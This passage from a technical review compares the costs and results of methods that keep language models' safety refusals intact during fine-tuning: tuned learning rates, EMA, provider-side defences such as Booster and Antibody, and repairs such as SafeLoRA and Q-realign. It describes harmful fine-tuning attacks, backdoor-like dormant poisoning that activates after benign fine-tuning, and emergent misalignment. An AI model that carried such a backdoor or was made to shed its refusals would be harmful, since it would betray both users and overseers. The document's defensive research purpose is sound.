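This is ordinary training with the learning rate multiplied by 1 − η. The equivalence holds for both plain gradient descent and Adam, because Adam multiplies its step by the learning rate α only at the end. An η of 0.25 would lower the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.000015, which any developer could do without averaging weights. An η of 0.01 would lower it by only 1%, yet the reported ASR with that setting fell from 15.96% to 10.19%.

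The results fit a different procedure better, in which the program mixes the *original* weights back in. The paper does describe the method at one point as momentum with the original model's parameters. If d is the distance from the original and every step pushes the same way, then d settles where

d = (1 − η)(d + αu), so d = αu(1 − η)/η

At η = 0.25, the model could never move more than three steps from its starting point. Mixing only every five or ten updates would multiply that limit by five or ten. The table lists these distances alongside the published results for Dolly.

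| η | Mixing | Furthest distance, in steps | ASR | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Every update | 1.5 | 0.0% | 3.29 |
| 0.25 | Every update | 3 | 2.70% | 4.33 |
| 0.25 | Every 5 updates | 15 | 12.12% | 3.56 |
| 0.25 | Every 10 updates | 30 | 12.69% | 3.51 |
| 0.01 | Every update | 99 | 10.19% | 4.00 |
| None | Never | No limit | 15.96% | 4.46 |

ASR generally rises with distance, and the exception, at 99 steps, is within sampling error of the two rows above it. Under the first two procedures, mixing at every update should give almost the same result as mixing at every tenth. But usefulness doesn't follow the pattern, so this is only the best guess. The appendix lists the optimizer, learning-rate schedule and hardware, but not which weights each update started from.

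If the guess is right, EMA here acts as a penalty on distance from the original weights, like those in the previous section, and η sets its strength. The squared-distance penalty would then probably have performed poorly because its strength was too low.

### Counting the cost again

Kim and colleagues call grid search potentially "prohibitively expensive" and EMA lightweight. In a single run, EMA adds only a little arithmetic and one more copy of the weights. But EMA has its own settings, and the table above contains five configurations of them. The search for the best plain settings covered four hyperparameters. Testing the defaults, then one alternative value for each hyperparameter in turn, would also take five configurations, though the actual search may have been larger.

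One epoch on Dolly took about 45 minutes on two RTX A6000 cards, or 1.5 GPU-hours. Five one-epoch runs take 7.5 GPU-hours with either approach, which costs $6 at an assumed 80 cents per GPU-hour. Settings that train slowly can cost more because they need more epochs. If the chosen learning rate needs five epochs where the default needed one, a single run takes 7.5 GPU-hours, and the developer has to repeat it for every new dataset.

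Whether tuning or EMA is cheaper depends mainly on K0, the number of runs the developer would have made anyway. For a developer who already tries five learning rates to get the best task score, EMA would cost more because it adds runs and code, while tuning adds only safety tests. A developer who would otherwise accept the default settings needs at least four more runs to tune them, and could avoid those runs by using EMA with published settings.

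However, the published settings are unclear. The description of the experiments has η fixed at 0.1, but the results table lists 0.25 for the 2.70% result. A developer unsure of the value or the procedure might try both values with two procedures. That takes four runs, hardly fewer than in the search EMA was meant to replace. It also takes an engineer's time, and one hour at the wages METR paid costs more than all ten runs counted above.

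Kim and colleagues also tried a simpler method, mixing the original weights into the fine-tuned model. An equal mix brought the ASR below 3% and kept usefulness fairly steady. Searching over the mixing ratio takes only one training run, because each new ratio requires only a new mixture and another test.

### Whether the loss of safety is avoidable

The claim that developers can largely avoid the loss seems to contradict *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, which presents the trade-off as a limit on fine-tuning itself. One of its theorems covers fine-tuning that keeps the weights within a distance ε of the aligned model:

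safety gap after ≤ L · ε + safety gap before

The safety gap is how far the model's loss on the original alignment data exceeds the lowest possible loss, and L measures how steeply that loss can change near the aligned model. The theorem shows that safety can worsen by at most L · ε, though it may not worsen at all. This is a reason to keep movement small, as Kim and colleagues also recommend.

The matching theorem for the task puts an upper bound on the remaining task gap:

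task gap after ≤ task gap before − ‖g‖²/(2L′)

where g is the task gradient at the aligned model and L′ limits how quickly that gradient can change. There is no ε in this formula, although a model that can't move can't learn. The bound needs ε to be at least ‖g‖/L′, and for smaller movements it gives no rate of exchange between safety and ability.

The same paper's experiments show a trade-off, but not in refusals. The team aligned a Llama-2-7B base model on Orca, as a stand-in for safety data, and measured how its loss on Orca changed. A penalty on movement kept that loss low but limited learning more than mixing in alignment data did. Orca contains general instructions, so a higher loss on it may or may not come with more harmful answers.

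Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, make a stronger case that damage is unavoidable, because they prove a lower bound. They assume three conditions:

1. A small number of directions in weight space matter for a safety behaviour, and the loss curves sharply along them.
2. The task gradient at first points almost entirely away from those directions.
3. The curvature of the task loss bends the path of training back towards them.

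Under the third condition, movement along the sensitive directions grows with t², where t is the learning rate times the number of updates. The damage grows with the square of that movement, so early in training it is at least proportional to t⁴, and doubling t multiplies this lower bound by 16.

The same law suggests that much of the damage can be avoided by giving up some task progress. Early progress on the task is roughly proportional to t, so halving t loses about half of that progress but cuts the guaranteed damage to a sixteenth. Lowering the learning rate and training for proportionally more epochs leaves t unchanged, so the theory predicts the same damage. However, Kim and colleagues found less damage with slow settings even when they trained for longer. The theory treats training as a smooth path with no randomness between batches, so the avoidable damage may come from that randomness.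 Comparing runs with the same t but different learning rates would test this.

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and found that harmfulness rose every time, including with ordinary mathematics and dialogue summaries. With full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA, the overlap between the weight changes and the sensitive directions mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the safer ones. They tested whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but they did not test the fourth-power growth, and they say that computing the curvature in the third condition still takes too much compute. Guo and colleagues describe the geometry differently. They found that alignment makes the loss around safety behaviour flatter, and that harmless fine-tuning then sharpens it again in the late layers.

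Not all fine-tuning damages safety. Llama 2 stayed safe after training on Orca, and in tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, harm usually rose in the first two epochs and then fell. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly in general, may not always occur either. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it "far from universal" across 12 open models. Their title, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, suggests that excessive training is the cause.

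But careful settings can reduce accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral all lost more safety on most tasks, but they usually became more accurate too. Mistral, initially the least safe of the three, lost a good deal of safety even at the lower rate. Zhang and colleagues suspect that earlier studies underestimated the problem by using well-aligned models and cautious learning rates. Kim and colleagues' main results come from a well-aligned model. Most of the safety loss seems avoidable when the model is well aligned and the data is harmless. A developer with a less well-aligned model, or a task that needs a high learning rate, will probably have to give up some accuracy or add another method.

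### Choosing the optimizer

Another option is to change the optimizer. Most language models are pretrained with AdamW, a version of Adam, but some laboratories now use Muon, which treats each weight matrix as a whole instead of scaling every weight separately. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained one small GPT-2 model with each, then fine-tuned both models with several optimizers on mathematics, instructions and code. For a given amount of learning, each model forgot least when full fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. Models fine-tuned with plain gradient descent could learn the tasks but forgot much more.

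Their explanation starts from a standard approximation:

increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

where Δθ is the change in the weights and H describes how the pretraining loss curves around the original model. Different optimizers lead to models with different activations, and so with different H. For example, AdamW produces sparser inputs to each layer than Muon does. An optimizer's updates tend to suit the kind of model it produced, and cause less forgetting there.

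They also compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on Llama-2-7B, which Meta pretrained with AdamW. At the learning rate that gave each method its best mathematics result, LoRA forgot less, as earlier work had found. Across all learning rates and saved checkpoints, full fine-tuning with AdamW did better, because at a lower rate it could learn as much as LoRA and forget less. The results on Dolly look similar, with an ASR of 15.96% for full fine-tuning at the default settings, 4.62% after tuning and 3.72% for LoRA. A developer with compute for only one run may still do better with LoRA, since the advantage of full fine-tuning appeared only after a search.

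All of this evidence concerns general knowledge, and refusals may behave differently. It is also unclear whether choosing a model pretrained with Muon would help. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that whether Muon or AdamW is the better choice for later fine-tuning depends on how much data the model saw in pretraining. For most developers, keeping AdamW for models pretrained with it is the practical choice because it adds no tuning work, whereas any other optimizer needs its own learning-rate search.

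### Zeroth-order refinement

Some optimizers don't compute gradients by working backwards through the network. A zeroth-order method shifts the weights slightly in a random direction v, then in the opposite direction, and compares the losses:

estimated gradient = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v

Here f is the loss and β is the size of the shift. This needs two forward passes and no backward pass, so it saves memory. It also favours weights around which the loss stays low, because it never measures the loss at θ itself.

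Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, use zeroth-order updates as a short extra stage after safety training. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on safety data for 100 ordinary steps. To find which layers safety depended on most, they then disturbed each layer separately, once with noise and once by storing it at lower precision. They applied the zeroth-order updates only to those layers. Safety training took 1,147 seconds and the refinement another 152, or 13.3% more. The refinement needed about a third of the memory, so it added about 4% to the GB-hours of safety training.

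The benefit was modest. Under aggressive compression, with weights and activations both cut to 4 bits, the share of answers that Llama Guard labelled unsafe fell from 25.0% to 17.7%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 prompts, which would make the difference 2.2 standard errors. Most of the other improvements were 1 to 4 percentage points, too small for a test of that size to confirm. Without any disturbance, the refined model was no safer. Liu and colleagues checked whether the extra steps alone explained the benefit, and found that ten zeroth-order steps helped more on average than ten more ordinary ones.

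The main experiments test robustness to noise and reduced precision, not to later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning pushes the weights in a consistent direction, so a model that resists random noise might still lose its refusals when fine-tuned. The method is more relevant to a developer who compresses a model before release. Storing only the weights of the original Llama model at 4 bits raised its ASR on HarmBench from 10.7% to 21.0%, so a safety test on the uncompressed model would have missed about half of the compressed model's unsafe answers.

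The 13.3% again covers one run with the settings already chosen. The method adds six settings: the step size, the size of the shift, the number of updates, the number of layers, and two for scoring the layers. Trying two values for each of the first three takes eight refinements, or about 20 minutes, slightly longer than the safety training they follow. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the eight refinements cost less than a dollar, and the safety tests needed to choose among the resulting models would cost more.

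## Methods applied before or after fine-tuning

A developer can also preserve alignment with little or no change to the fine-tuning run. The model's provider can train the model beforehand to resist later damage, or the developer can repair it after fine-tuning. Either approach moves most of the cost out of the run, which changes who pays and how often.

### Training a model to resist later damage

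Vaccine and Booster, both from 2024, change the provider's safety training. Vaccine assumes that harmful fine-tuning does damage by shifting the model's internal activations. At each training step, it finds the small shift that would most increase the loss on a refusal, then trains the model to refuse despite that shift. Each step therefore takes two forward-backward passes instead of the usual one.

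Booster simulates a harmful change to the weights instead. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, minimize

f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

where f is the loss on refusals, h is the loss on harmful answers and α is the size of the simulated step. The bracket measures how much one harmful step would help the model learn harmful answers, so making it small slows that learning down. Each training step needs three passes, one for f and two for h.

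Antibody adds a second layer of protection during fine-tuning. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, first train the model so that harmful examples produce only small gradients. During fine-tuning, they then score each example by

r = log [p(training answer) / p(standard refusal)]

and give examples with higher scores more weight in the batch. A harmful example gets little weight as long as the model finds a refusal more probable than the harmful answer.

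The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B on one A100 GPU. The fine-tuning data was 1,000 examples, 80% school mathematics and 20% harmful.

| Method | Alignment, hours | Fine-tuning, hours | Harmful answers | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.00 | 0.26 | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Vaccine | 1.98 | 0.16 | 23.6% | 11.7% |
| Booster | 5.09 | 0.26 | 9.1% | 16.3% |
| Antibody | 5.81 | 0.46 | 1.2% | 15.1% |

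The shorter fine-tuning time seen with Vaccine is probably not a real saving, since Huang and colleagues measured the same fine-tuning time with and without it. They also found that Booster made alignment take 3.4 times as long, rather than 5.1 times.

Antibody added 0.20 hours (12 minutes) to a fine-tuning run, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as minimal. That made the run 77% longer, and a ten-hour run would presumably grow by several hours. The benefit depends on the data. When the data contained no harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time after plain training and 1.0% with Antibody, so a firm with clean data would reduce harmful answers by about one percentage point.

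In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combine Vaccine and Booster in a single procedure that needs about four passes per alignment step. The benefit of the extra pass is unclear. After fine-tuning on purely harmful data, the combined model refused two of ten test prompts, or four when the combined training was repeated, while a model with Booster alone refused five. The combined model's answers got the best score from OpenAI's moderation tool, but ten prompts are far too few to rank the methods, and the team didn't measure task performance. An earlier combination by Huang and colleagues lowered harmful answers from 45.1% to 41.2% on average.

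### How many models repay the provider's cost

Suppose a provider-side method adds F hours to alignment and v₁ hours to each fine-tuning run, while a method used only during fine-tuning adds v₂ hours to each run. The provider-side method takes less time in total once the number of runs exceeds

N = F / (v₂ − v₁)

Based on the timings in the table, F is 4.09 hours for Booster and 4.81 for Antibody, while v₁ is 0 for Booster and 0.20 for Antibody. The next table compares both with three methods from earlier sections, using those three methods' typical overheads on a 0.26-hour run.

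| Method used in every run | Extra time per run | Runs to repay Booster | Runs to repay Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in 10% safety examples | 0.026 hours | 158 | Never |
| KL penalty with a reference forward pass | 0.13 hours | 32 | Never |
| SafeGrad without a reference model | 0.26 hours | 16 | 81 |

If the combined method's fourth pass adds another hour to Booster's alignment time, the method needs about 40 runs before its total added time is as low as the KL penalty's. In Nguyen and colleagues' timings, Lisa added 13.8 GB of memory to each run but no time, so none of these methods would ever add as little time as Lisa.

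These figures count runs, which equal the number of models only if each model takes one run. With eight runs per model, Booster overtakes the KL penalty at the fourth model. Fewer runs are needed if each one is longer, and four would be enough at 2.6 hours each.

The number of runs rises again if the provider has to search for its own settings. Huang and colleagues found that with Booster, 5.2% of answers were harmful at λ = 20, 23.4% at 50 and 77.2% at 100. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share from 8.3% to 72.4%. Each trial needs a new alignment run and then a fine-tuning run to test it, so trying eight settings adds about 42 hours and raises the 32 runs to 322. But methods used during fine-tuning also have settings, and a provider may have to choose those again for each customer's data.

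Real alignment also takes far longer than an hour. The final preference-training runs for Olmo 3 took 1,947 GPU-hours. If Booster lengthened them by the same factor as it did here, it would add about 8,000 GPU-hours, which would take about 61,000 short runs to recover. Huang and colleagues expect one aligned model to serve millions of fine-tuning requests. A service of that size would still save compute overall, but a laboratory with a few hundred customers would not.

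### What a provider cannot foresee

The calculation assumes that the methods protect equally well, but a provider has to choose the protection before seeing any user's data. Booster's protection weakens as the fine-tuning dataset grows. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on film reviews mixed with 10% harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 3.8% with 500 training examples to 8.3% with 1,000 and 50.9% with 2,500.

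Antibody held up better over long training, with harmful answers staying below 10% for up to 100 epochs. They rose significantly, however, once the learning rate reached 0.0001, ten times the 0.00001 used in Nguyen and colleagues' main tests. In Lee and colleagues' LoRA experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model learned mathematics best at 0.0002 or more, so a developer could exceed the range in which Antibody protects the model just by choosing the best learning rate for the task. The share of harmful answers also depends on the type of data. After fine-tuning on general instructions with harmful examples mixed in, 24.2% of answers from Antibody's model were harmful, compared with 11.4% from Lisa's.

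A company can cap the learning rate and the number of examples if it runs the fine-tuning service itself, but not if it publishes the model's weights. Developers who download the weights still need to test for safety.

### How SafeLoRA repairs an adapter

Repair starts from the finished model, so the developer knows what the damage is. SafeLoRA, which Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, introduced, edits a trained adapter without any further training or data. For each weight matrix that has an adapter, it takes four steps:

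1. Subtract the unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's, giving V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. For Llama 2, these are the chat model and the base model.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
3. Multiply the adapter's update ΔW by C, and measure the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave it alone.

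For example, let V be a 2-by-2 matrix with 0.3 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. C then has 0.285 and 0.032 on its diagonal, and an update of (1, 1) becomes (0.285, 0.032). The similarity between these two vectors is 0.78, so SafeLoRA replaces the update if τ is 0.8 and keeps it if τ is 0.35.

The example also shows that C isn't a true projection, because it shrinks the whole update. Hsu and colleagues present C as a fast approximation to the exact projection V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. But when V is square and invertible, as in this example, the exact formula gives the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged. The exact version did work in their tests, perhaps because the real V is close to singular.

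In a matrix 4,096 wide, C multiplies an update by ‖V‖/4,096 on average over all directions. This probably removes most of the update unless the aligned and unaligned weights are very far apart. The results are consistent with this. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 95.8%. Applying C to every adapted matrix reduced it to 3.0%, the same as the original model's. The usefulness score also returned to within 0.03 of the original. Deleting the adapter would have done much the same. Comparing SafeLoRA with deleting the adapter only from the matrices it selects would show how much the direction of V contributes.

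Repairing only some of the layers is more useful. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, then set the threshold τ to 0.35, which changed about 11% of the adapted layers. ASR fell from 45.5% to 8.8%, and the summary score only from 50.7% to 49.8%. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller effect for SafeLoRA. After fine-tuning on general instructions with 10% harmful examples, SafeLoRA lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 44.2% to 34.0%, though a different threshold might have done better.

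SafeLoRA needs the unaligned weights, which not every provider publishes. Hsu and colleagues found that a developer can make a substitute by fine-tuning the aligned model on a few harmful examples. Their adapters covered only two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. Storing V, the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights, for those 64 matrices takes about 2 GB, far less than a full base model. The repair can load V one layer at a time, so it needs little GPU memory.

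*CSULoRA* (2026) proposes a gentler edit that keeps the part of the update matching the alignment direction and weakens the rest by degrees. The method also needs the base weights.

### Repair during compression

Many developers compress a model before deployment by quantizing it, or storing its numbers with fewer bits. In Q-realign, Tan and colleagues use this step to restore refusals. They first train a linear classifier for each layer of the original aligned model to separate the layer's activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones. This takes about ten minutes on a CPU, and the classifiers work for every model fine-tuned from the same original.

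They then quantize the fine-tuned model layer by layer, adjusting the scaling and clipping of its numbers. On 50 harmless prompts, they keep each layer's output close to what it was. On 150 harmful prompts, they minimize

log(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the quantized activation, and w and b come from the classifier. This pushes harmful prompts back to the side where the aligned model used to refuse them.

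For a 7-billion-parameter model, the process takes 1.4 GPU-hours on an A6000, or about 40 minutes on a consumer RTX 4090, and uses 7.0 GB of memory. Plain fine-tuning took 14.5 GPU-hours in the same study. Lisa added 2.2 GPU-hours, and Panacea, which trains a protective change to the weights alongside the task, added 33.8.

Q-realign takes the same amount of compute however long the fine-tuning took, so it suits long runs. If Lisa always adds 15% to fine-tuning time, Q-realign adds less only when fine-tuning takes more than about nine GPU-hours. For a one-hour run, Lisa would add nine minutes and Q-realign 84. A developer who would have quantized the model anyway can subtract the time ordinary quantization takes from Q-realign's 84 minutes.

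At 8 bits, Q-realign lowered harmful answers from 44.2% to 8.7% on the contaminated instructions, and MMLU accuracy fell from 48.3% to 47.8%. On clean data, harmful answers fell from 3.1% to 0.8%. With weights and activations at 4 bits, harmful answers fell to 2.9%, but accuracy dropped to 28.4%, close to guessing. Tan and colleagues point out that this low harm figure is meaningless because the answers are barely coherent. Their measures don't cover over-refusal, which seems a real risk for a method that pushes harmful-looking prompts towards refusal.

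*HyperSafe* (2026) trains one network that generates a small safety add-on for any new fine-tuned model in a single forward pass. On models not used to train the network, harmful answers fell from 19–31% to below 1%, and task accuracy stayed within 1% on average. Training the network first requires fine-tuning models in several domains. That work is spread over all the models the network later repairs, so the break-even formula applies here too.

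### Searching without retraining

A developer can change a repair setting without retraining the model. *SafeMERGE* (2025), for example, describes tuning SafeLoRA's threshold between 0.1 and 1.0. Computing C takes under a hundredth of a second on an H100. Even if that figure covers only one matrix, repairing all 64 takes about half a second, so evaluation takes up almost all of the time for each trial.

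The table shows the extra cost of trying eight settings if a plain run costs $5, a safety test costs 26 cents including the judge, and the developer would otherwise have made one run. It excludes the task tests that each repaired model also needs.

| Method | Extra training or repair | Safety tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, runs 50% longer | $55 | $2 | $57 |
| Q-realign, at 80 cents per GPU-hour | $9 | $2 | $11 |
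| SafeLoRA | Less than 1 cent | $2 | $2 |

A developer who has already tuned the learning rate using plain fine-tuning runs can repair the best model from that search, but would have to train again to add a penalty. Repair also works on a model already in use if someone discovers a safety problem later. Measuring how results vary between seeds still takes several training runs.

Repairing a model through further training gives up part of this advantage, though the training can be very short. *TRACE* (2026) calls repeating full alignment for every customized model computationally prohibitive, but Guo and colleagues restored refusals in their damaged Llama model with only ten safety examples.

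### What repair can lose or miss

Repair can remove part of what the model learned. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured such accuracy losses with SafeLoRA. Sometimes the repair also improves safety only slightly. After Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on clean summaries, SafeLoRA lowered the summary score from 49.0% to 47.6% and ASR from 7.3% to 7.0%, which is one fewer unsafe answer in 330.

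Simple repairs also seem to work less well after severe damage. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) compared task arithmetic, which adds a fixed "safety" change to the weights, with repeating the fine-tuning under SafeGrad. The table gives the share of harmful prompts refused, averaged over seven tests.

| Model and task | After fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
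| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% |

The repair takes seconds, compared with hours for retraining. But the safety change comes from a separate model that Seth and colleagues had given extra preference training, which someone has to do once. Each result also comes from a single run. On mathematics, the repaired model refused more than the original had (80.3%), so it needs an over-refusal test. SCRUB, another repair in the same library, reduced the mathematics score to zero.

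A general repair can also miss the harm that matters most to a particular business. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Fine-tuning lowered refusals on general safety tests from 91.5% to 87.5%, and the repair raised them to 93.5%. But the share of answers that justified a decision by traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8% with fine-tuning, and was still 91.7% after the repair. A lender that chose its repair setting by the general tests would have released that model.

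## The three families compared on one account

Few experiments test methods from different families on the same model and data, and most of those give safety results without costs. A developer who wants to compare the families therefore has to work out most of the costs separately.

### Replay, penalties and merging under one protocol

The broadest of these comparisons is *Unforgotten Safety*, in which Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics, film reviews or code. Half of their 10,000 safety examples were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that look harmful. Every fine-tuning run used the same learning rate. Besides A-GEM, which corrects updates using stored safety examples, and EWC, a weight penalty, they tried four methods from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones:

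- DER (dark experience replay) stores safety examples with the aligned model's raw scores for each token, and penalizes changes in those scores.
- Refresh learning replays stored safety examples and adds a small unlearning step before each update.
- LwF (learning without forgetting) penalizes changes in the model's last hidden layer on the task data, so it needs no safety examples.
- MagMax merges two models after training. For each weight, it keeps the value from whichever model moved further from the base model, the safety-trained one or the fine-tuned one.

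The table gives their results for harmless task data.

| Method | Maths ASR | Maths score | Film reviews ASR | Film reviews score | Code ASR | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
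| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

The three methods with stored safety examples kept ASR below 2% on every task. Their effect on task performance is harder to judge. The mathematics test had only 500 problems, so a difference of less than about 5 points, such as DER's 2.8-point loss, could be chance. Refresh's loss on film reviews and EWC's loss on code are too large to be explained by chance.

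EWC's penalty seems to have been too weak for mathematics and too strong for code. On mathematics the model learned the task but lost most of its safety, while on code it lost more than half of its task score. Tuning the penalty strength separately for each task might have fixed both problems. But Alssum and colleagues don't report penalty strengths, tuning budget, training times or memory use, so we can't tell from their results whether EWC is a poor method or just hard to tune.

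With 10% harmful examples in the mathematics data, cutting the stored safety examples from 250 to 50 raised DER's ASR only from 2.3% to 3.5%. At 200 tokens per example, this also reduces the stored scores from about 3.2 GB to 0.6 GB.

After fine-tuning on the contaminated data, the methods also differed in over-refusal. Across the three tasks, DER's ASR was 1.7% to 5.9% and Lisa's was 1.2% to 6.6%. DER refused 8.9% to 16.1% of harmless prompts and Lisa refused 8.5% to 23.5%, compared with about 1% after plain fine-tuning. Mixing in refusals gave an ASR of 5.8% to 7.2%, but Alssum and colleagues didn't measure its over-refusal.

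LwF's results seem the best here, with an ASR of 2.1% to 4.3% and at most 3.0% over-refusal, but they need checking. All three of its ASRs and two of its three task scores on contaminated data are identical to those on clean data, which suggests a copying error. With 20% harmful examples, its ASR on mathematics was 55.6%. LwF copies the aligned model's behaviour only on the task data, so it could easily fail when that data is harmful, and the true ASR with 10% harmful examples may be much higher than the published figure.

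The ranking also changed with the model. With contaminated mathematics data, Lisa had a lower ASR than DER on Gemma-2B (0.6% against 4.0%) but solved fewer problems (21.0% against 32.6%). On Mistral-7B, DER had the lower ASR (7.1% against 19.5%).

None of the six methods relies only on the learning rate, batch size or weight averaging. Kim and colleagues' work on Llama 2 comes closest to a comparison with that family. In that work, tuned settings protected the model about as well as replay.

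### Time and memory for five methods

Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, do report the resources used for training. They study models that an attacker has altered before release so that they behave safely until someone fine-tunes them on harmless data. They fine-tuned an altered Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics, using one RTX 6000 Ada card. Plain fine-tuning gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.5%, an over-refusal rate of 3.2% and a mathematics score of 61.6%.

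| Method | What it changes | Seconds per step | Peak memory | ASR | Over-refusal | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDelta | Weights, after training | 2.73 | 23.7 GB | 4.0% | 14.8% | 48.1% |
| Safety-mix | Training data | 2.98 | 23.7 GB | 0.5% | 56.0% | 61.7% |
| Lisa | Training data and loss | 2.71 | 29.4 GB | 1.5% | 21.2% | 64.7% |
| AsFT | Loss | 2.87 | 34.0 GB | 87.0% | 12.8% | 64.6% |
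| Lookahead | Loss | 3.16 | 32.6 GB | 1.0% | 7.6% | 62.5% |

Lookahead, their own method, previews each update and adds a penalty only if that update would make refusals less likely on harmful requests or more likely on harmless ones.

The slowest method takes only 17% longer per step than the fastest, while ASR ranges from 0.5% to 87.0% and over-refusal from 7.6% to 56.0%, so time per step is almost useless for choosing between these methods. Memory varies more, by 43%, and can matter more because it may determine which card a developer has to rent. All five methods fit on the 48 GB card used here, but Nguyen and colleagues measured a peak of 53.9 GB for Lisa when fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, which would not fit.

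The 17% slowdown adds 15 minutes to a 2,000-step run. Lee, Patil and colleagues tried four penalty strengths for Lookahead, and at the speed in the table the three extra runs would take 5.3 GPU-hours, or 21 times as long as the slowdown. A later user could probably skip that search, because on Qwen3-4B, the language model used for it, ASR stayed between 0.5% and 1.5% and the mathematics score between 73.0% and 74.4% at every strength from 10 to 300.

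The comparison favours Lookahead in two ways. Its developers chose its strength setting using the same benchmarks on which they reported results, and they describe no similar search for the older methods. AsFT was also unlikely to do well, because it keeps training close to a direction computed from the aligned model, and this comparison used the altered model as the aligned one.

Over-refusal depended heavily on where the refusals came from. On Qwen3-4B, mixing in an outside safety dataset gave 84.4% over-refusal, while mixing in refusals the model wrote itself gave 44.0%. For Lisa, switching from the outside dataset to the model's own refusals cut over-refusal from 37.2% to 6.0%. Measurements of training time don't capture either difference.

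Most developers start from a model that nobody has tampered with and have less to gain. When Lee, Patil and colleagues fine-tuned the original Qwen3-4B on the same mathematics data, ASR rose from 0.5% to 9.5%. Lookahead reduced it to zero, but over-refusal was 9.6% instead of 3.6%.

### Why results from separate papers disagree

Results from different papers cannot be combined to fill the gaps because the experiments differ too much. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, looked at 24 methods published within about a year and found that researchers had tested over 60% of them on a combination of datasets that nobody else used. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that the papers introducing SafeLoRA and SaLoRA, two widely cited methods, also used different layers, LoRA ranks, learning rates, numbers of epochs, harmful questions and judges.

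Lisa shows how far apart the results can be. Three teams tested it on harmless data with versions of Llama-2-7B:

- Alssum and colleagues found that it lowered ASR on mathematics from 66.0% to zero.
- Huang and colleagues, who invented it, found no real difference on film reviews.
- Hossain and colleagues found that it made the model less safe, with an ASR of up to 39%, compared with 12% to 25% for plain LoRA and Vaccine.

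Several differences in the experiments could explain this. Alssum and colleagues did the original safety training themselves, so Lisa could rehearse examples from the same collection. Hossain and colleagues started from Meta's chat model, whose safety data is not public, so Lisa's examples had to come from another source. For mathematics, Hossain and colleagues trained for 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, while Alssum and colleagues trained for 3 epochs at 0.00005. Hossain and colleagues also counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, while Alssum and colleagues used Llama Guard to judge answers. A model that learned to answer harmful requests safely without a refusal phrase would do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

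SafeTuneBed is a software toolkit meant to remove such differences by providing shared datasets, shared tests and a standard way to plug in a method. Its first experiments covered four methods, seven datasets and three levels of harmful data, and took about 200 GPU-hours. That is 84 combinations at about 2.4 GPU-hours each, including the tests.

However, the toolkit doesn't tune every method equally. Hossain and colleagues took most training settings from earlier papers and kept Lisa's penalty strength at 1 throughout. Trying four learning rates for every combination would have taken roughly 800 GPU-hours. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) has the same weakness because it uses one learning rate and one seed for all six of its LoRA-based methods.

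### A worked example

No published comparison includes the search, so the example below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much the search can matter.

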